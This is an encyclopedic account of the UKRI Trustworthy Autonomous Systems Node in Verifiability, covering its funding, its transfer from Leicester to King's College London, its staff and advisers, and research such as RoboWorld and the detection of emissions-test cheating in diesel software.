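# The UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Verifiability: founding, funding and people

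## The funding programme and the award to Leicester, 2019 to 2020

The UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Verifiability was a British research project on how to check that robots and other autonomous systems behave as they should. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that brings together the country's research councils, launched it in the autumn of 2020 with about £3 million. It was one of six "nodes", multi-university projects that each studied one aspect of trustworthiness.

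According to UKRI's launch notice, the node was based at the University of Leicester under Professor Mohammad Reza Mousavi. It became a King's College London project only when Mousavi moved there in August 2021. King's can be mistaken for the node's founder because it had belonged to the wider programme since June 2020, before any node existed, but that was through a different grant for a different purpose.

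### What the programme was meant to study

University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* counts driverless cars, drones, robots, automated software and "smart" devices as autonomous systems. They all gain information about their surroundings, learn, adapt and make decisions with little or no human control. Industry already uses such systems, mostly in specific and controlled conditions. UKRI (2021) explained in a later call for proposals that unexpected and harmful behaviour is more likely in uncontrolled places, where people are all around and many more things can vary.

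One answer is verification, which UKRI's *Verification and correctness* defines for software as an assessment of how well it satisfies defined requirements, including those for safety, security and performance. Suppose a delivery robot must stop whenever a person stands within a metre of it. An engineer might prove mathematically that the control program always follows this rule, test the robot in thousands of trials, or fit a monitor that checks its behaviour while it operates. All of these methods require a precisely stated rule and a robot built so that the rule can be checked. Verifiability is the extent to which a system meets these conditions. It is harder to achieve in systems that learn, because the program may change after the engineer has checked it.

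### The Strategic Priorities Fund

The money came from the Strategic Priorities Fund, which the government announced in its 2017 Industrial Strategy White Paper. According to Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) Final Evaluation* (2026), which UKRI commissioned, the fund spent about £831 million on 34 programmes in two waves: £334 million on 15 programmes from 2018, and £497 million on 19 more from 2019. The fund was a response to criticisms in the Nurse Review, a 2015 review of British research funding, that the research councils had committed their budgets years ahead and left little room for new ventures, that interdisciplinary research fared poorly, and that councils and government departments did not coordinate well. According to the fund's business case, mid-sized programmes of around £10 million to £15 million also tended to go unfunded.

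Councils told the evaluators that they had been less possessive than usual about the new money because it belonged to no council in particular. UKRI chose the programmes centrally and left their design to the councils. The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme went to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), one of UKRI's councils. A table in the technical annex, Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) evaluation* (2026), places the programme in the second wave, at a cost of £33.9 million, or about 4% of the fund. It also lists the government partners as the Ministry of Defence, the Department for Transport, the culture department and the national security side of the Cabinet Office.

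The programme was small by UKRI's standards. The government announced the TAS money for five years, which works out at less than £7 million a year. The National Audit Office's *UK Research and Innovation* (2025) gives UKRI's total budget for 2023-24 as £9.6 billion.

### From a "Big Idea" to the Hub

The programme originated in EPSRC's Big Ideas initiative. King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* (2022) calls it "community-led", which suggests that the idea came from researchers rather than ministers. The science minister, Chris Skidmore, announced £34 million over five years on the last weekend of October 2019, and the government's publicity was about robots that might look after the elderly. UKAuthority's *BEIS invests in care robots research* also mentioned personal shoppers and robots that select mortgages, while G3ict's *United Kingdom* (2019) listed helping people up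 after a fall, checking that they take their medicine and delivering meals. Research Professional News dated UKRI's announcement to 28 October.

The research UKRI then commissioned was much more abstract. UKRI planned a Hub to coordinate the programme, connected to a set of nodes that would do fundamental research on particular topics.

The competition for the Hub was already under way when Skidmore spoke. UKRI had arranged a public meeting about it for 18 October 2019, and applicants had until 12 December to submit outlines. The call, reproduced in ARPAS-UK's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, offered up to £11.7 million for up to four years from 1 June 2020. An outside panel would review the outlines, and successful applicants would then submit full proposals for peer review and be interviewed.

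In June 2020 UKRI announced the winner, a team from Southampton, Nottingham and King's led by Professor Sarvapali Ramchurn of Southampton. The University of Southampton put the Hub's allocation at £12 million, evidently rounding up the call's £11.7 million, and counted more than 60 partners, including BAE Systems, Boeing, the BBC and Unilever. About £4 million was for "pump-priming", small grants to help start new lines of research. Horizon's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, a description from the Nottingham side, lists the Hub's other duties as coordinating the nodes, training people, dealing with government, industry and the public, and acting as the programme's "shop window".

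The Hub grant brought King's College London into the programme. King's College London's *Building trust in Autonomous Systems* (2020) announced the college's part on 4 June 2020, with Professor Luc Moreau, head of its informatics department, as the Hub's deputy director. The college's research database entry, *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub*, records its share as £2,167,330 from 1 September 2020, three months after the start date in the call. The entry lists eleven King's investigators, who do not include Mousavi, then at Leicester.

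### The competition for the nodes

EPSRC opened the second competition in December 2019. The University of Cambridge's *Trustworthy autonomous systems* (2019), a notice for its physicists, listed the call on 12 December, the day outlines for the Hub were due. Applicants for the nodes had until 20 February 2020, about ten weeks, to submit their outlines. They therefore had to explain how they would work with the Hub before anyone knew who its members would be.

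The call offered up to £20.5 million for seven nodes, each with about £3 million over 42 months. (An even split would have given each a little over £2.9 million.) My Research Connect's *UKRI Funding Available for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Research Nodes* sets out the seven topics:

- trust
- responsibility
- resilience
- security
- functionality
- verifiability
- governance and regulation

Each application had to address one of them. UKRI expected teams to mix disciplines and would accept a leader from any field it supports, so a lawyer or a philosopher could in principle have led a node. The research was to be fundamental, but applicants could add work on practical uses in partnership with the people who would use the results. The planned start was 1 October 2020.

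In the autumn UKRI announced six nodes:

| Node | Leader | Lead university |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Shane Windsor | Bristol |
| Governance and Regulation | Subramanian Ramamoorthy | Edinburgh |
| Resilience | Radu Calinescu | York |
| Security | Neeraj Suri | Lancaster |
| Trust | Helen Hastie | Heriot-Watt |
| Verifiability | Mohammad Reza Mousavi | Leicester |

The nodes covered six of the seven topics in the call, all except responsibility. At least some started a month later than planned. The University of York gave 1 November 2020 as the first day of the Resilience Node, and Cranfield University's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Security* gives the same date for the Security Node, in which Cranfield was Lancaster's partner.

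Leicester's winning proposal brought together five universities and disciplines ranging from mathematics and mechanical engineering to ethics. According to RoboStar's *£6M awarded to interdisciplinary projects on verification and resilience of autonomous systems*, the proposal aimed to develop a single approach to verification, with new and rigorous techniques to automate it. Members of RoboStar, a robotics research group at York, took part in both the Verifiability and Resilience nodes.

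### What the grant was worth

RoboStar and the University of York's *Trustworthy Autonomous System* both give the Verifiability Node's award as £3 million, which is clearly a rounded figure. Aarhus University's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Verifiability* gives the EPSRC grant reference, EP/V026801/1, and the length, 42 months, but not the amount.

The sister projects suggest that the approximation is a good one. Cranfield gives the Security Node's funding as £3,011,796, and York said that the Resilience Node had received just over £3 million. The University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh to lead £3.2 million project into the Governance and Regulation* (2020) gives £3.2 million for its project. EPSRC appears to have kept close to the figure in its call, with some variation between nodes.

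The £3 million was not the whole cost of the work. British universities price a research project at its full economic cost, which covers the time of permanent staff, the buildings and the administration as well as the wages of the researchers whom the project hires. UKRI normally pays 80% of that and expects the universities to find the rest. The node call stated its budget on this basis. If £3 million was 80%, the full cost was

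£3,000,000 ÷ 0.8 = £3,750,000,

and the universities between them had to cover the remaining £750,000. UKRI's part, over 42 months, came to

£3,000,000 ÷ 42 ≈ £71,000 a month.

According to York, an award of about the same size paid for the Resilience Node's team of 13 investigators and seven postdoctoral researchers. The investigators would ordinarily have had other duties too. The National Audit Office put the mean value of a grant that UKRI awarded by competition in 2022-23 at £0.5 million, so the Verifiability Node received about six times the average.

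A node reported at £3.7 million and one reported at £3 million may have had the same grant, because a headline figure can be either the UKRI award or the cost of the whole project. Cranfield University's *New research network to improve security for autonomous systems* describes the Security Node as a £3.7 million project and explains that the total includes contributions from industry. However, if the UKRI award covered 80% of the full economic cost, that cost would be £3.76 million, nearly the same figure, without counting industry contributions.

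### Why the totals differ, and the missing seventh node

Published totals for the TAS programme range from £33 million to £34 million, mostly because of rounding. The evaluators' table and G3ict's report of October 2019 both give £33.9 million, which rounds to the £34 million in Skidmore's announcement and in *Strategic Priorities Fund*, the web page on which UKRI still describes the programme. The £33 million in the press notices of 2020 appears to be the same sum rounded down. UKRI's call of February 2021 gives £33.7 million without explanation. This may reflect a small revision of the budget, but a difference of £200,000 is negligible in a programme of this size.

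Sources also differ on the number of nodes. Some give seven because that was the plan. Horizon's *Nottingham experts join drive to establish Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, from June 2020, refers to plans for "a further seven nodes", and Horizon's description of the Hub mentions seven "to be awarded". Both were accurate when written. The King's College London page of April 2022 is out of date, as it still has the Hub coordinating seven nodes at £3 million each, a year and a half after UKRI had announced six. University of Southampton's *Centre for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* correctly gives six.

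UKRI did eventually fund research on responsibility, in another form. In February 2021 it invited proposals on how to design autonomous systems so that people can trace who is responsible for the systems' decisions and failures. It offered up to £3 million, again at 80% of full economic cost, for up to four grants of between £400,000 and £700,000, each lasting 30 months from 1 January 2022. The terms were strict because of the fund the money came from. UKRI would not allow late starts or, except in exceptional circumstances, extensions, and grant holders had to report immediately any departure of more than 5% from the year's planned spending.

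UKRI described the four new grants as a complement to the existing programme, not as a substitute for a node that it had failed to award. Even so, they resemble a seventh node split into four, because they cover responsibility, the topic that the six nodes left out, and together are worth about as much as one node. The budget also fits this reading, since six nodes at roughly £3 million each would have used about £18 million of the £20.5 million on offer. The call does not give UKRI's reason for stopping at six, which may have been that no application on responsibility was good enough.

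At least three projects came from the call. Riley interviewed their leaders, Lars Kunze, Shannon Vallor and Ibrahim Habli, in *AI & Taking Responsibility*, an episode of the Hub's podcast. The website Autonomy and Verification lists another TAS project on responsibility, Computational Agent Responsibility. If it came from the same call, it would bring the total to four, the maximum allowed. All were much smaller than a node. For verification, UKRI had kept to the original design of one large grant to one consortium, which the University of Leicester led in the autumn of 2020.

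## The move to King's College London, the people and the partners

The node was a Leicester project because Mohammad Reza Mousavi was professor of data-oriented software engineering there, and most of the grant left when he did. According to his web page, he took a bachelor's degree in computer engineering in 1999 and a master's in software engineering in 2001, both at Sharif University of Technology in Iran, and a doctorate in computer science in 2005 at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands. He was a postdoctoral researcher at Reykjavik University and an assistant and then associate professor at Eindhoven, and later became professor of computer systems engineering at Halmstad University in Sweden. He also held guest posts at Delft and at Chalmers and Gothenburg.

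His main field is model-based testing. An engineer writes a model, a precise description of how a system should respond in each situation, and a program derives tests from it. For the delivery robot that must stop near people, the model might have two states, moving and stopped, and rules for switching between them. The program generates sequences of events that exercise the rules, such as a second person appearing just as the first steps away, runs the robot through them and compares each response with the model. The robot fails if it does anything the model rules out. Passing is evidence that the robot follows the model, but not proof, because the robot can meet far more sequences of events than anyone could test. Mousavi has mostly applied the method to cyber-physical systems, in which software controls machinery, and to software product lines, which are families of related programs.

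Some of Mousavi's earlier projects resemble parts of the node. He lists an Icelandic grant from 2007 to 2010 for a "unifying framework" for operational semantics, which describes step by step what a program does as it runs. In Sweden he led one project on testing systems in which several processes run at once, and another on automotive standards. He also collaborated on a European project on railway signalling.

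### The transfer of the grant

Mousavi's Leicester staff page gives 15 August 2021 as the date of his move to King's College London. The page was last edited on 1 July, so he apparently posted the notice six weeks before the move. King's College London's *Professor Mohammad Reza Mousavi* confirms the year. If the node started on 1 November 2020, as its sister projects did, it was nine and a half months old when he moved and had 32 and a half months left.

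UKRI awards a research grant to a university, not to the academic who leads it. The university employs its own researchers, pays the project's costs and passes on the other universities' shares. When the principal investigator changes jobs, the old university can propose a new leader or, if the funder and the new university agree, transfer the grant. In a transfer, the funder closes the first grant and opens a second for the remaining work, with the same number but the suffix /2 instead of /1.

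The Verifiability Node's original grant reference, EP/V026801/1, had changed to EP/V026801/2 by 2022, when Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues acknowledged the new one in *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Through Verifiability*, an article about the project for the magazine *Computer*. An unrelated grant in UKRI's public database, *Quantum Algorithms for Nonlinear Differential Equations*, shows the same pattern. Its reference also ends in /2, and a link labelled "TRANSFER_FROM" connects it to an earlier project.

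The article does not give the value of the second grant, but the dates allow an estimate. If the universities had spent the £3 million evenly, the amount remaining in August 2021 would have been

£3,000,000 × 32.5 ÷ 42 ≈ £2.3 million.

The true figure may well have been higher, because projects tend to spend slowly while they are recruiting. It would have been lower if Leicester kept some money for the work that stayed there.

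Whatever the sum, it was not new money, so adding the two grants together counts most of it twice. The same problem arises in *Stop Killer Robots in UK Universities* (Griffiths, Andrés Sánchez and colleagues, 2022), a campaign group's survey of research that might contribute to autonomous weapons. It lists two grants for a project at Sheffield and Southampton, one with a reference ending in /1 and worth £1,335,148, the other with a reference ending in /2 and worth £1,262,837. They add up to about £2.6 million, but if the second was a transfer of the first, the project had only about half that. Adding the Verifiability Node's two grants together would likewise turn its £3 million into more than £5 million.

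King's was already part of the programme's Hub and its Governance and Regulation Node, which Griffiths and colleagues describe as a collaboration between Edinburgh, Heriot-Watt, Glasgow, King's, Nottingham and Sussex. When Mousavi arrived, King's began leading a node as well.

### From five universities to seven

In November 2020 RoboStar counted five universities in the Verifiability Node but named only Leicester (the leader), York and Sheffield. An anonymous copy of the node's later website lists seven sites: London, York, Manchester, Leeds, Durham, Sheffield and Leicester. The copy includes publications from 2023, so it dates from that year or later. It is weak evidence by itself, but the article in *Computer* confirms the universities of eight of the eleven people on the website's management board.

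The two additions are almost certainly London and Durham. "London" is King's, which had no part in the node before Mousavi brought the grant there. Effie Lai-Chong Law, a specialist in how people use computers, is at Durham and was previously a professor at Leicester. Without these two universities, exactly five remain on the list: Leicester, York, Sheffield, Manchester and Leeds.

Manchester is the least certain of the five because Michael Fisher, who led the node's work on how autonomous systems make decisions, had earlier been at Liverpool. He and Louise Dennis worked there on Verifiable Autonomy, an EPSRC project with roboticists in Bristol and control engineers in Sheffield. The Autonomy and Verification Network, which Fisher leads, began as a laboratory at Liverpool and became a network when its members left for other universities. If Fisher was still at Liverpool when the outlines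 were due in February 2020, the application may have named Liverpool. But nobody on the management board gives Liverpool as their university, and the board has a second Manchester professor, Gavin Brown.

Like Mousavi and Law, the mathematician Ivan Tyukin probably left Leicester. The article in *Computer* lists him at King's, although Mousavi and colleagues' own version still links his name to a staff page in Leicester's mathematics department. None of the article's eleven authors, who come from six universities, gives Leicester as an affiliation. Leicester, which had won the grant two years earlier, kept a place on the management board through Genovefa Kefalidou.

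The node grew from five universities to seven as its members changed jobs and took their parts of the project with them. It recruited no new teams, as far as the evidence shows.

### The people

The table combines the management board on the node's website with the author list from the article in *Computer*. It shows where people worked after the move.

| Person | University | Role in the node | Field |
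|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammad Reza Mousavi | King's | Principal investigator | Model-based testing |
| Ana Cavalcanti | York | Deputy | Software engineering for robots |
| Michael Fisher | Manchester | Deputy | Verification of autonomous robots |
| Jim Woodcock | York | Site leader | Mathematical methods for software |
| Rob Hierons | Sheffield | Site leader | Automatic generation of tests |
| Rob Richardson | Leeds | Site leader | Robotics |
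| Effie Lai-Chong Law | Durham | Site leader | Human-computer interaction |
| Gavin Brown | Manchester | Site leader | Machine learning |
| Bilal Kaddouh | Leeds | Case studies officer | Aerial robotics |
| Genovefa Kefalidou | Leicester | Engagement and node liaison officer | Human-computer interaction |
| José Miguel Rojas | Sheffield | Publicity officer | Software testing |
| Louise Dennis | Manchester | Author, not on the board | Programming of decision-making agents |
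| Jan Oliver Ringert | King's | Author, not on the board | Model-based software engineering |
| Ivan Tyukin | King's | Author, not on the board | Mathematics of AI |

Much of the team came from two established research groups. Cavalcanti, Woodcock and Hierons belonged to RoboStar, which Cavalcanti leads. According to RoboStar, their task was to define notations precise enough for engineers to use them to check many kinds of properties, by proof or by testing. Fisher and Dennis had long collaborated on software agents, which are programs that choose actions to achieve goals. The University of Manchester's *Trusted Digital Systems* lists the node alongside projects to verify robots for space and nuclear sites, so the Manchester researchers were used to settings where failure has serious consequences.

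The Leeds engineers worked on the machines themselves. Richardson builds robots that operate in the air, on the ground, in water and underground, and Kaddouh develops drones for tasks such as inspecting infrastructure. This experience made Kaddouh a natural choice to look after the case studies, one of which was about a firefighting drone.

Woodcock also held posts at Aarhus University in Denmark and Southwest University in China. The Danish post probably explains why Aarhus has a page about a British grant, although Aarhus is not one of the node's seven sites.

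Sources differ on who led the project. The University of York describes it as led by Mousavi, Cavalcanti and Woodcock and leaves out Fisher, whereas the node's website lists Cavalcanti and Fisher as deputies. The difference matters little, because York was describing the project to its own readers, and Cavalcanti and Woodcock were its professors.

The original announcement listed ethics as one of the project's disciplines, but nobody in the table is a professional philosopher. Computer scientists seem to have done most of the work on ethics, in particular Dennis, whose interests include programs that reason about ethical questions. This probably steered the work towards ethical rules that a machine can follow and away from the question of which rules to choose.

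Some people in the table may not have been co-investigators, the academics named on a grant who share in directing the research. The site leaders are the most likely to have been, since each was responsible for a university's part of the work. There is also early evidence for three of them, as RoboStar's announcement listed Cavalcanti and Woodcock as leading at York and Hierons at Sheffield. It is less clear whether the three officers were co-investigators. It is also less clear for Dennis, Ringert and Tyukin, because writing an article about a project does not show that someone had a formal role in it.

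The postdoctoral researchers are even harder to identify. The Resilience Node had seven on a similar award, so the Verifiability Node may well have had about as many. Its publication list includes work on testing by James Baxter and Maciej Gazda with Cavalcanti and Hierons, and work on quantum programs by Gabriel Pontolillo with Mousavi. Any of the three may have worked on the grant, but their joint papers do not establish who paid them.

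### Advisers and project partners

The node also had an advisory board of eleven people from outside the consortium, according to the TAS Verifiability Node website. Six of them worked for companies:

- Dejanira Araiza Illan, a robotics engineer at Johnson & Johnson
- Sebastian Conran, chief executive of Consequential Robotics
- Thierry Lecomte, a research director at ClearSy, a French specialist in safety-critical systems
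- Joost Noppen, a software researcher at BT
- Colin O'Halloran, technical director of D-RisQ, a software verification firm
- Rich Walker, managing director of the Shadow Robot Company, which makes robotic hands

Henry Tse came from Connected Places Catapult, a British centre that promotes innovation in transport and cities. The other four were researchers: Raja Chatila, an emeritus professor of robotics; Danit Gal of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence; Koen Hindriks, a professor of AI at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam; and Kristin Yvonne Rozier, an aerospace engineer.

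At least two of the advisers already had direct knowledge of the node's work. Chatila and Fisher had both contributed to a 2021 chapter on trustworthy AI, from which Mousavi and colleagues took the term "beneficiality", meaning that a system makes decisions for its users' benefit. Gal and Fisher had both worked on a paper about a standard for fail-safe design. The board evidently provided expertise and contacts rather than an independent audit.

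A project partner is an organisation that formally pledges support to a grant, such as money, staff time or equipment. An adviser may contribute only advice, and their employer may have pledged nothing, so the advisers' employers are not necessarily the node's industrial partners.

Three of the advisers' employers formally backed the TAS programme, but through other nodes. Griffiths and colleagues, who took their lists of partners from EPSRC's grant records, list D-RisQ as a partner of the Governance and Regulation Node, along with the Civil Aviation Authority, Microsoft and NASA's Ames Research Center. They list Shadow Robot and Consequential Robotics as partners of the Trust Node, along with Age UK, Dyson and Honda. Their survey did not cover Leicester or King's, the two universities that held the Verifiability Node's grant.

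The Verifiability Node seems to have had its own industrial partners. When York announced the project, Cavalcanti looked forward to working with partners "in a variety of industries", and the node's website had a heading for them. The anonymous copy has no names under that heading, perhaps because the original displayed logos. The sister nodes list 15 and 17 organisations, so a dozen or more would not be surprising. BT, ClearSy and the other advisers' employers are plausible candidates, but a seat on the advisory board is not enough to count any of them as a partner.

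## The research that the grant paid for

The node's members explained in *Computer* why they thought verifiability mattered. Mousavi and colleagues use a definition in which people trust a system when they believe it will help them achieve their goals, particularly in uncertain and risky situations. Trust in an ordinary machine depends mostly on reliability, so people trust a lift that works every time. An autonomous system also makes decisions, so its users need to know whether those decisions benefit them. This property, called beneficiality, concerns why a system does something as well as what it does.

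A system can be reliable without being beneficial. Mousavi and colleagues mention the robot in *The Terminator*, which would be less dangerous if it broke down more often. A more realistic example, which some of them also studied, is a diesel car that reliably passes the official emissions test by cleaning its exhaust properly, but then pollutes more than the law allows on the road, harming the people who breathe the air.

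Stronger verification gives more confidence in software, so proof that a robot always acts reliably and beneficially would be a good reason to trust it. This argument works well for reliability but is harder to apply to beneficiality. Verification compares a system with a specification, so somebody first has to write down what counts as a benefit and for whom. A delivery robot's customer wants it to be quick, while pedestrians want it to be slow and keep its distance, and no proof can settle whose interests should come first.

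### Why one method is not enough

An autonomous system may follow decisions that programmers fixed in advance, adapt in response to feedback, or choose actions to suit its own goals as circumstances change. Engineers can check these systems through proof, testing, runtime monitoring, which checks a system while it works, and simulation. In a simulation, engineers put the system in a virtual world to try situations that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage.

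Each method has a weakness that another can partly cover. A proof that the delivery robot always stops a metre from people might depend on its camera detecting everyone. Tests at night might show that the camera misses people in dark clothes. A monitor could catch cases that the testers never thought of, but perhaps only when the robot was already too close. Mousavi and colleagues therefore wanted a "corroborative" collection of methods and rejected a single universal language or tool.

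Results from different methods do not automatically fit together. For example, a proof about a program that moves in discrete steps has no obvious connection to a track test that measures continuous speed. The node's long-term goal was a "unifying framework", a common mathematical basis on which engineers could combine such results.

### The verified autonomy store

The framework was meant to make possible a verified autonomy store. TAS Verifiability Node's *Vision* describes it as a British repository of verified systems, components and algorithms, inspired by app stores. As Mousavi and colleagues describe it, the store would work like this:

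1. A developer submits a component, such as a navigation program, and the store verifies it.
2. If the component passes, the store publishes it in a package with models of the platforms and environments it suits, the properties it satisfies and the evidence for them.
3. When the developer changes the component, or adds a new platform or environment, the store verifies the package again automatically.
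4. The store adds new evidence as it arrives, such as test results from robots in use.

Other developers could then reuse the component without paying to verify it from scratch, which Mousavi and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive. Combining components is the hard part. An obstacle detector that reports once a second and a navigation program designed to receive ten reports a second may each work alone, but a robot that uses both could crash. The store would therefore also have to check how components work together and how the whole system behaves.

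The TAS Verifiability Node expected to need "about ten years" to develop the science and engineering needed for a store, nearly three times the length of its 42-month grant. In *Computer*, its members promised only foundational research that would make a store possible, so it would be unfair to judge the grant by whether a working store existed when the funding ended.

### The work plan

The node divided its research into eight work packages and two strands that ran across them. Mousavi and colleagues do not assign these to universities, so the last column of the table is inferred from the researchers' fields and posts.

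| Part | Subject | Most relevant expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Package 1 | Models and concepts | York |
| Package 2 | Unifying framework | York |
| Package 3 | Compositions and transitions | York |
| Package 4 | Physical platforms | Leeds |
| Package 5 | Cyber-physical systems | King's, Sheffield |
| Package 6 | Adaptation and learning | King's, Manchester |
| Package 7 | Symbolic AI: intentions, policies and ethics | Manchester |
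| Package 8 | Users | Durham, Leicester |
| Strand 1 | Case studies | Leeds |
| Strand 2 | Engagement | Leicester |

Packages 1 to 3 were probably the foundations, because the University of York also describes its part in the node as work on notations.

Packages 5 to 7 developed verification techniques for different kinds of system. Package 6 dealt with "subsymbolic" AI such as neural networks, whose behaviour depends on numbers learned from data, and Package 7 with symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules and goals. This matches the Autonomy and Verification Network's description of Manchester's part, which was to verify high-level decisions about matters such as ethics and regulations.

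Packages 4 and 8 and the two strands addressed the "reality gap", the difference between a tidy model and real machines and people.

### The firefighting drone and RoboWorld

The teams shared two case studies, a drone that finds and puts out fires in a building and a robotic arm that helps people to dress. For the arm, Mousavi and colleagues report combining several models from the bottom up into a larger one, but they give no measurements of how well this worked.

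*RoboWorld* (Baxter, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) describes the drone in much more detail. The drone comes from a challenge in a 2020 international robotics competition. The paper's full model of its control software has two controllers and nine state machines, and relies on 21 services from the drone's hardware, such as detecting a fire or spraying water.

RoboWorld is a restricted form of English for describing the conditions in which a robot is supposed to work. Carvalho's *Roboworld* gives sample sentences such as "The distance from the nest to the source is greater than 1 m." Roboticists usually have such conditions in mind but rarely write them down. Without a written description, a program that generates tests may produce useless ones, for example by starting the robot so close to an obstacle that no software could avoid a collision.

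An engineer first models the control software without specifying which camera or pump the drone will use. The RoboWorld document then describes the drone's surroundings, which consist of flat ground, one building, any number of fires and a home region, and gives the drone a tank of water that is either full or empty. A second part of the document connects each service to these surroundings, for instance by defining when the drone has detected a fire. Software translates the document into mathematics and combines it with the model of the control software. Engineers can use the result to generate tests or attempt proofs.

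This covers every environment that fits the description, whereas a simulation covers one at a time. But it depends on the description being complete. A RoboWorld description includes no wind or rain unless the engineer mentions them, so if the engineer forgot the wind, the drone would be verified only for windless conditions.

### Reinforcement learning for testing

Before each test, an engineer has to get the system into a known state, which can be slow. One way is to use a synchronising sequence, a series of inputs that leads to the same state wherever the system starts. For example, a dial might have positions 1, 2 and 3 and two buttons. Button A moves it forward one place, and from 3 back to 1. Button B moves it from 3 to 1 and otherwise does nothing. Pressing B, A, A, B leaves the dial at 1 wherever it started.

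Finding such a sequence is easy for a dial but hard for a system with thousands of states. Türker, Hierons and colleagues used trial and error to train a program to find these sequences. They presented the work in November 2021 as *Efficient state synchronisation in model-based testing through reinforcement learning* and reported that their algorithm produced shorter sequences. Since a tester may need the sequence before every test, even a slightly shorter one can save time over many tests.

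Three years after the node began, *Accelerating finite state machine-based testing using reinforcement learning* (Turker, Hierons and El-Fakih, 2024) extended the approach to another demanding part of testing, the sequences that reveal which state a system was in. Both pieces of work used AI to test systems, which is different from verifying systems that learn.

### Road rules and the problem of specification

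The node used model checking for decisions that follow explicit rules. In model checking, a program searches every state that a model can reach for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it returns the steps that led there; otherwise, the rule holds throughout the model. In 2021, Alves, Dennis and Fisher applied this method at two levels to a software agent that drives a vehicle and must obey road junction regulations. Mousavi and colleagues cite the work as an example of formally verifying rules written for humans.

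A typical rule for such an agent would be never to enter a junction while it believes another vehicle is coming. A model checker can prove that the agent always follows this rule. The vehicle could still crash if its camera missed a cyclist, because the agent's belief would then be false.

Rules also have to be made more exact before anyone can check that a machine follows them. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues point out in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022) that the Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users, tells an overtaking driver to return to the left "as soon as you can" but not to "cut in". Driving instructors spend much of their time explaining what such phrases mean in particular situations.

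A September 2021 workshop for the whole TAS programme led to a paper co-written by Mousavi. It sets out ten "intellectual challenges" in specifying what makes a system trustworthy: one for each of the six nodes' subjects, one common to the programme and three still evolving. The paper deliberately leaves open how to express these specifications in mathematics until people better understand what they should contain. This seriously limits verifiability, because nobody can prove that a robot meets a requirement that hasn't yet been stated.

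In *Trustworthiness by design*, Moreau and Mousavi (2024) summarised their parts of the work, by then published in *Communications of the ACM*, and still described this as an open problem. They wrote that requirements for safety-critical autonomous systems are often vague and flexible, and that checks at the design stage can be only part of the solution for a system that keeps learning.

### Detecting "doped" emissions software

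*Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (Biewer, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2020) defines doping as a deliberate change to a system's normal behaviour against the interests of its users or of society. For diesel cars, the requirement can be stated. A car without doped software, driven in nearly the same way twice, should produce nearly the same emissions. If a small change in the driving causes a large jump in emissions, the software may be detecting the official test.

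The difficulty lies in "nearly the same", because human drivers are never perfectly punctual. One of the definitions that Biewer and colleagues use, hybrid conformance, allows for this with two tolerances, one for time and one for value. Two signals conform if every point on each has a partner on the other that is close enough in both. Suppose the tolerances are 1 second and 2 km/h:

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
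|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned speed (km/h) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Driven speed (km/h) | 0 | 0 | 11 | 19 | 31 | 30 |

The driver was about a second late, so the signals differ by as much as 11 km/h and do not match when compared second by second. They still conform, because each point in one signal has a close match in the other. The planned 10 km/h at second 1 is matched by the driven 11 km/h at second 2, the planned 20 at second 2 by the driven 19 at second 3, and so on in both directions. The signals would not conform if the driver had reached 35 km/h at second 4, because the planned speed never comes within 2 km/h of that.

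In November 2020 the team put a three-year-old Nissan van on rollers and measured its nitrogen oxide emissions, first on the official European test cycle and then on three altered versions. One version changed the order of some sections, another repeated the whole cycle without a break, and the third made the speed rise and fall by up to 5 km/h. Speeds could differ from the official cycle by up to 15 km/h, and emissions by up to 180 mg/km.

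| Drive | Nitrogen oxides (mg/km) | Excess over official cycle (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| Official cycle, average of two runs | 182 | – |
| Reordered, run 1 | 392 | 210 |
| Reordered, run 2 | 316 | 134 |
| Repeated, run 1, second half | 382 | 200 |
| Repeated, run 2, second half | 408 | 226 |
| Wavy, run 1 | 483 | 301 |
| Wavy, run 2 | 632 | 450 |

Five of the six altered runs exceeded the limit of 180. A strict second-by-second comparison would have excluded three of those five because the driver had strayed too far from the planned speed. Allowing two or three seconds' leeway kept them in, which was the main practical argument for the new definition.

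The evidence of doping is strong but indirect, since the team measured the exhaust and did not examine the software. Chance is an unlikely explanation. The first half of each repeated run was the official cycle, and these halves gave 229 and 207 mg/km against the average of 182, so ordinary variation seems much smaller than most of the increases. A warm engine doesn't explain the results of the repeated runs either, because exhaust cleaning generally works better when the engine is hot. Biewer and colleagues concede that frequent acceleration could account for some of the increase in the wavy runs.

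The van emitted more than twice the legal limit of 80 mg/km even on the official cycle, where software designed to cheat should have kept emissions within the limit. Wear may be the reason, but tests on one van are not enough to confirm this.

### How much of this the node produced

The doping research was well advanced when the grant began. The researchers had published an earlier version in June 2020, and they tested the van in the node's first month. Most of them worked in Germany with other funding, and the node paid for only part of Mousavi's share. RoboWorld also had several funders, including the Royal Academy of Engineering, EPSRC through two other grants, and Brazilian agencies.

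Mousavi and colleagues cite ten works in their list of the node's "significant results". Eight date from 2021 or later, at least in their final versions. The other two, from 2004 and 2016, are much older than the node. Mousavi and colleagues cite them for the claim that the node formalised different kinds of model within one mathematical theory, so they presumably describe the theory and software that the node built on. The list includes no newer citation for that claim, and none for the combined model of the dressing robot.

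The article by Mousavi and colleagues in *Computer* was peer-reviewed, but it describes a project they ran themselves, so it is good evidence of what they were trying to do but weaker evidence of how much they achieved. The individual papers are a better guide to their achievements, provided the node gets only a share of the credit for them.

### Tools, talks and standards

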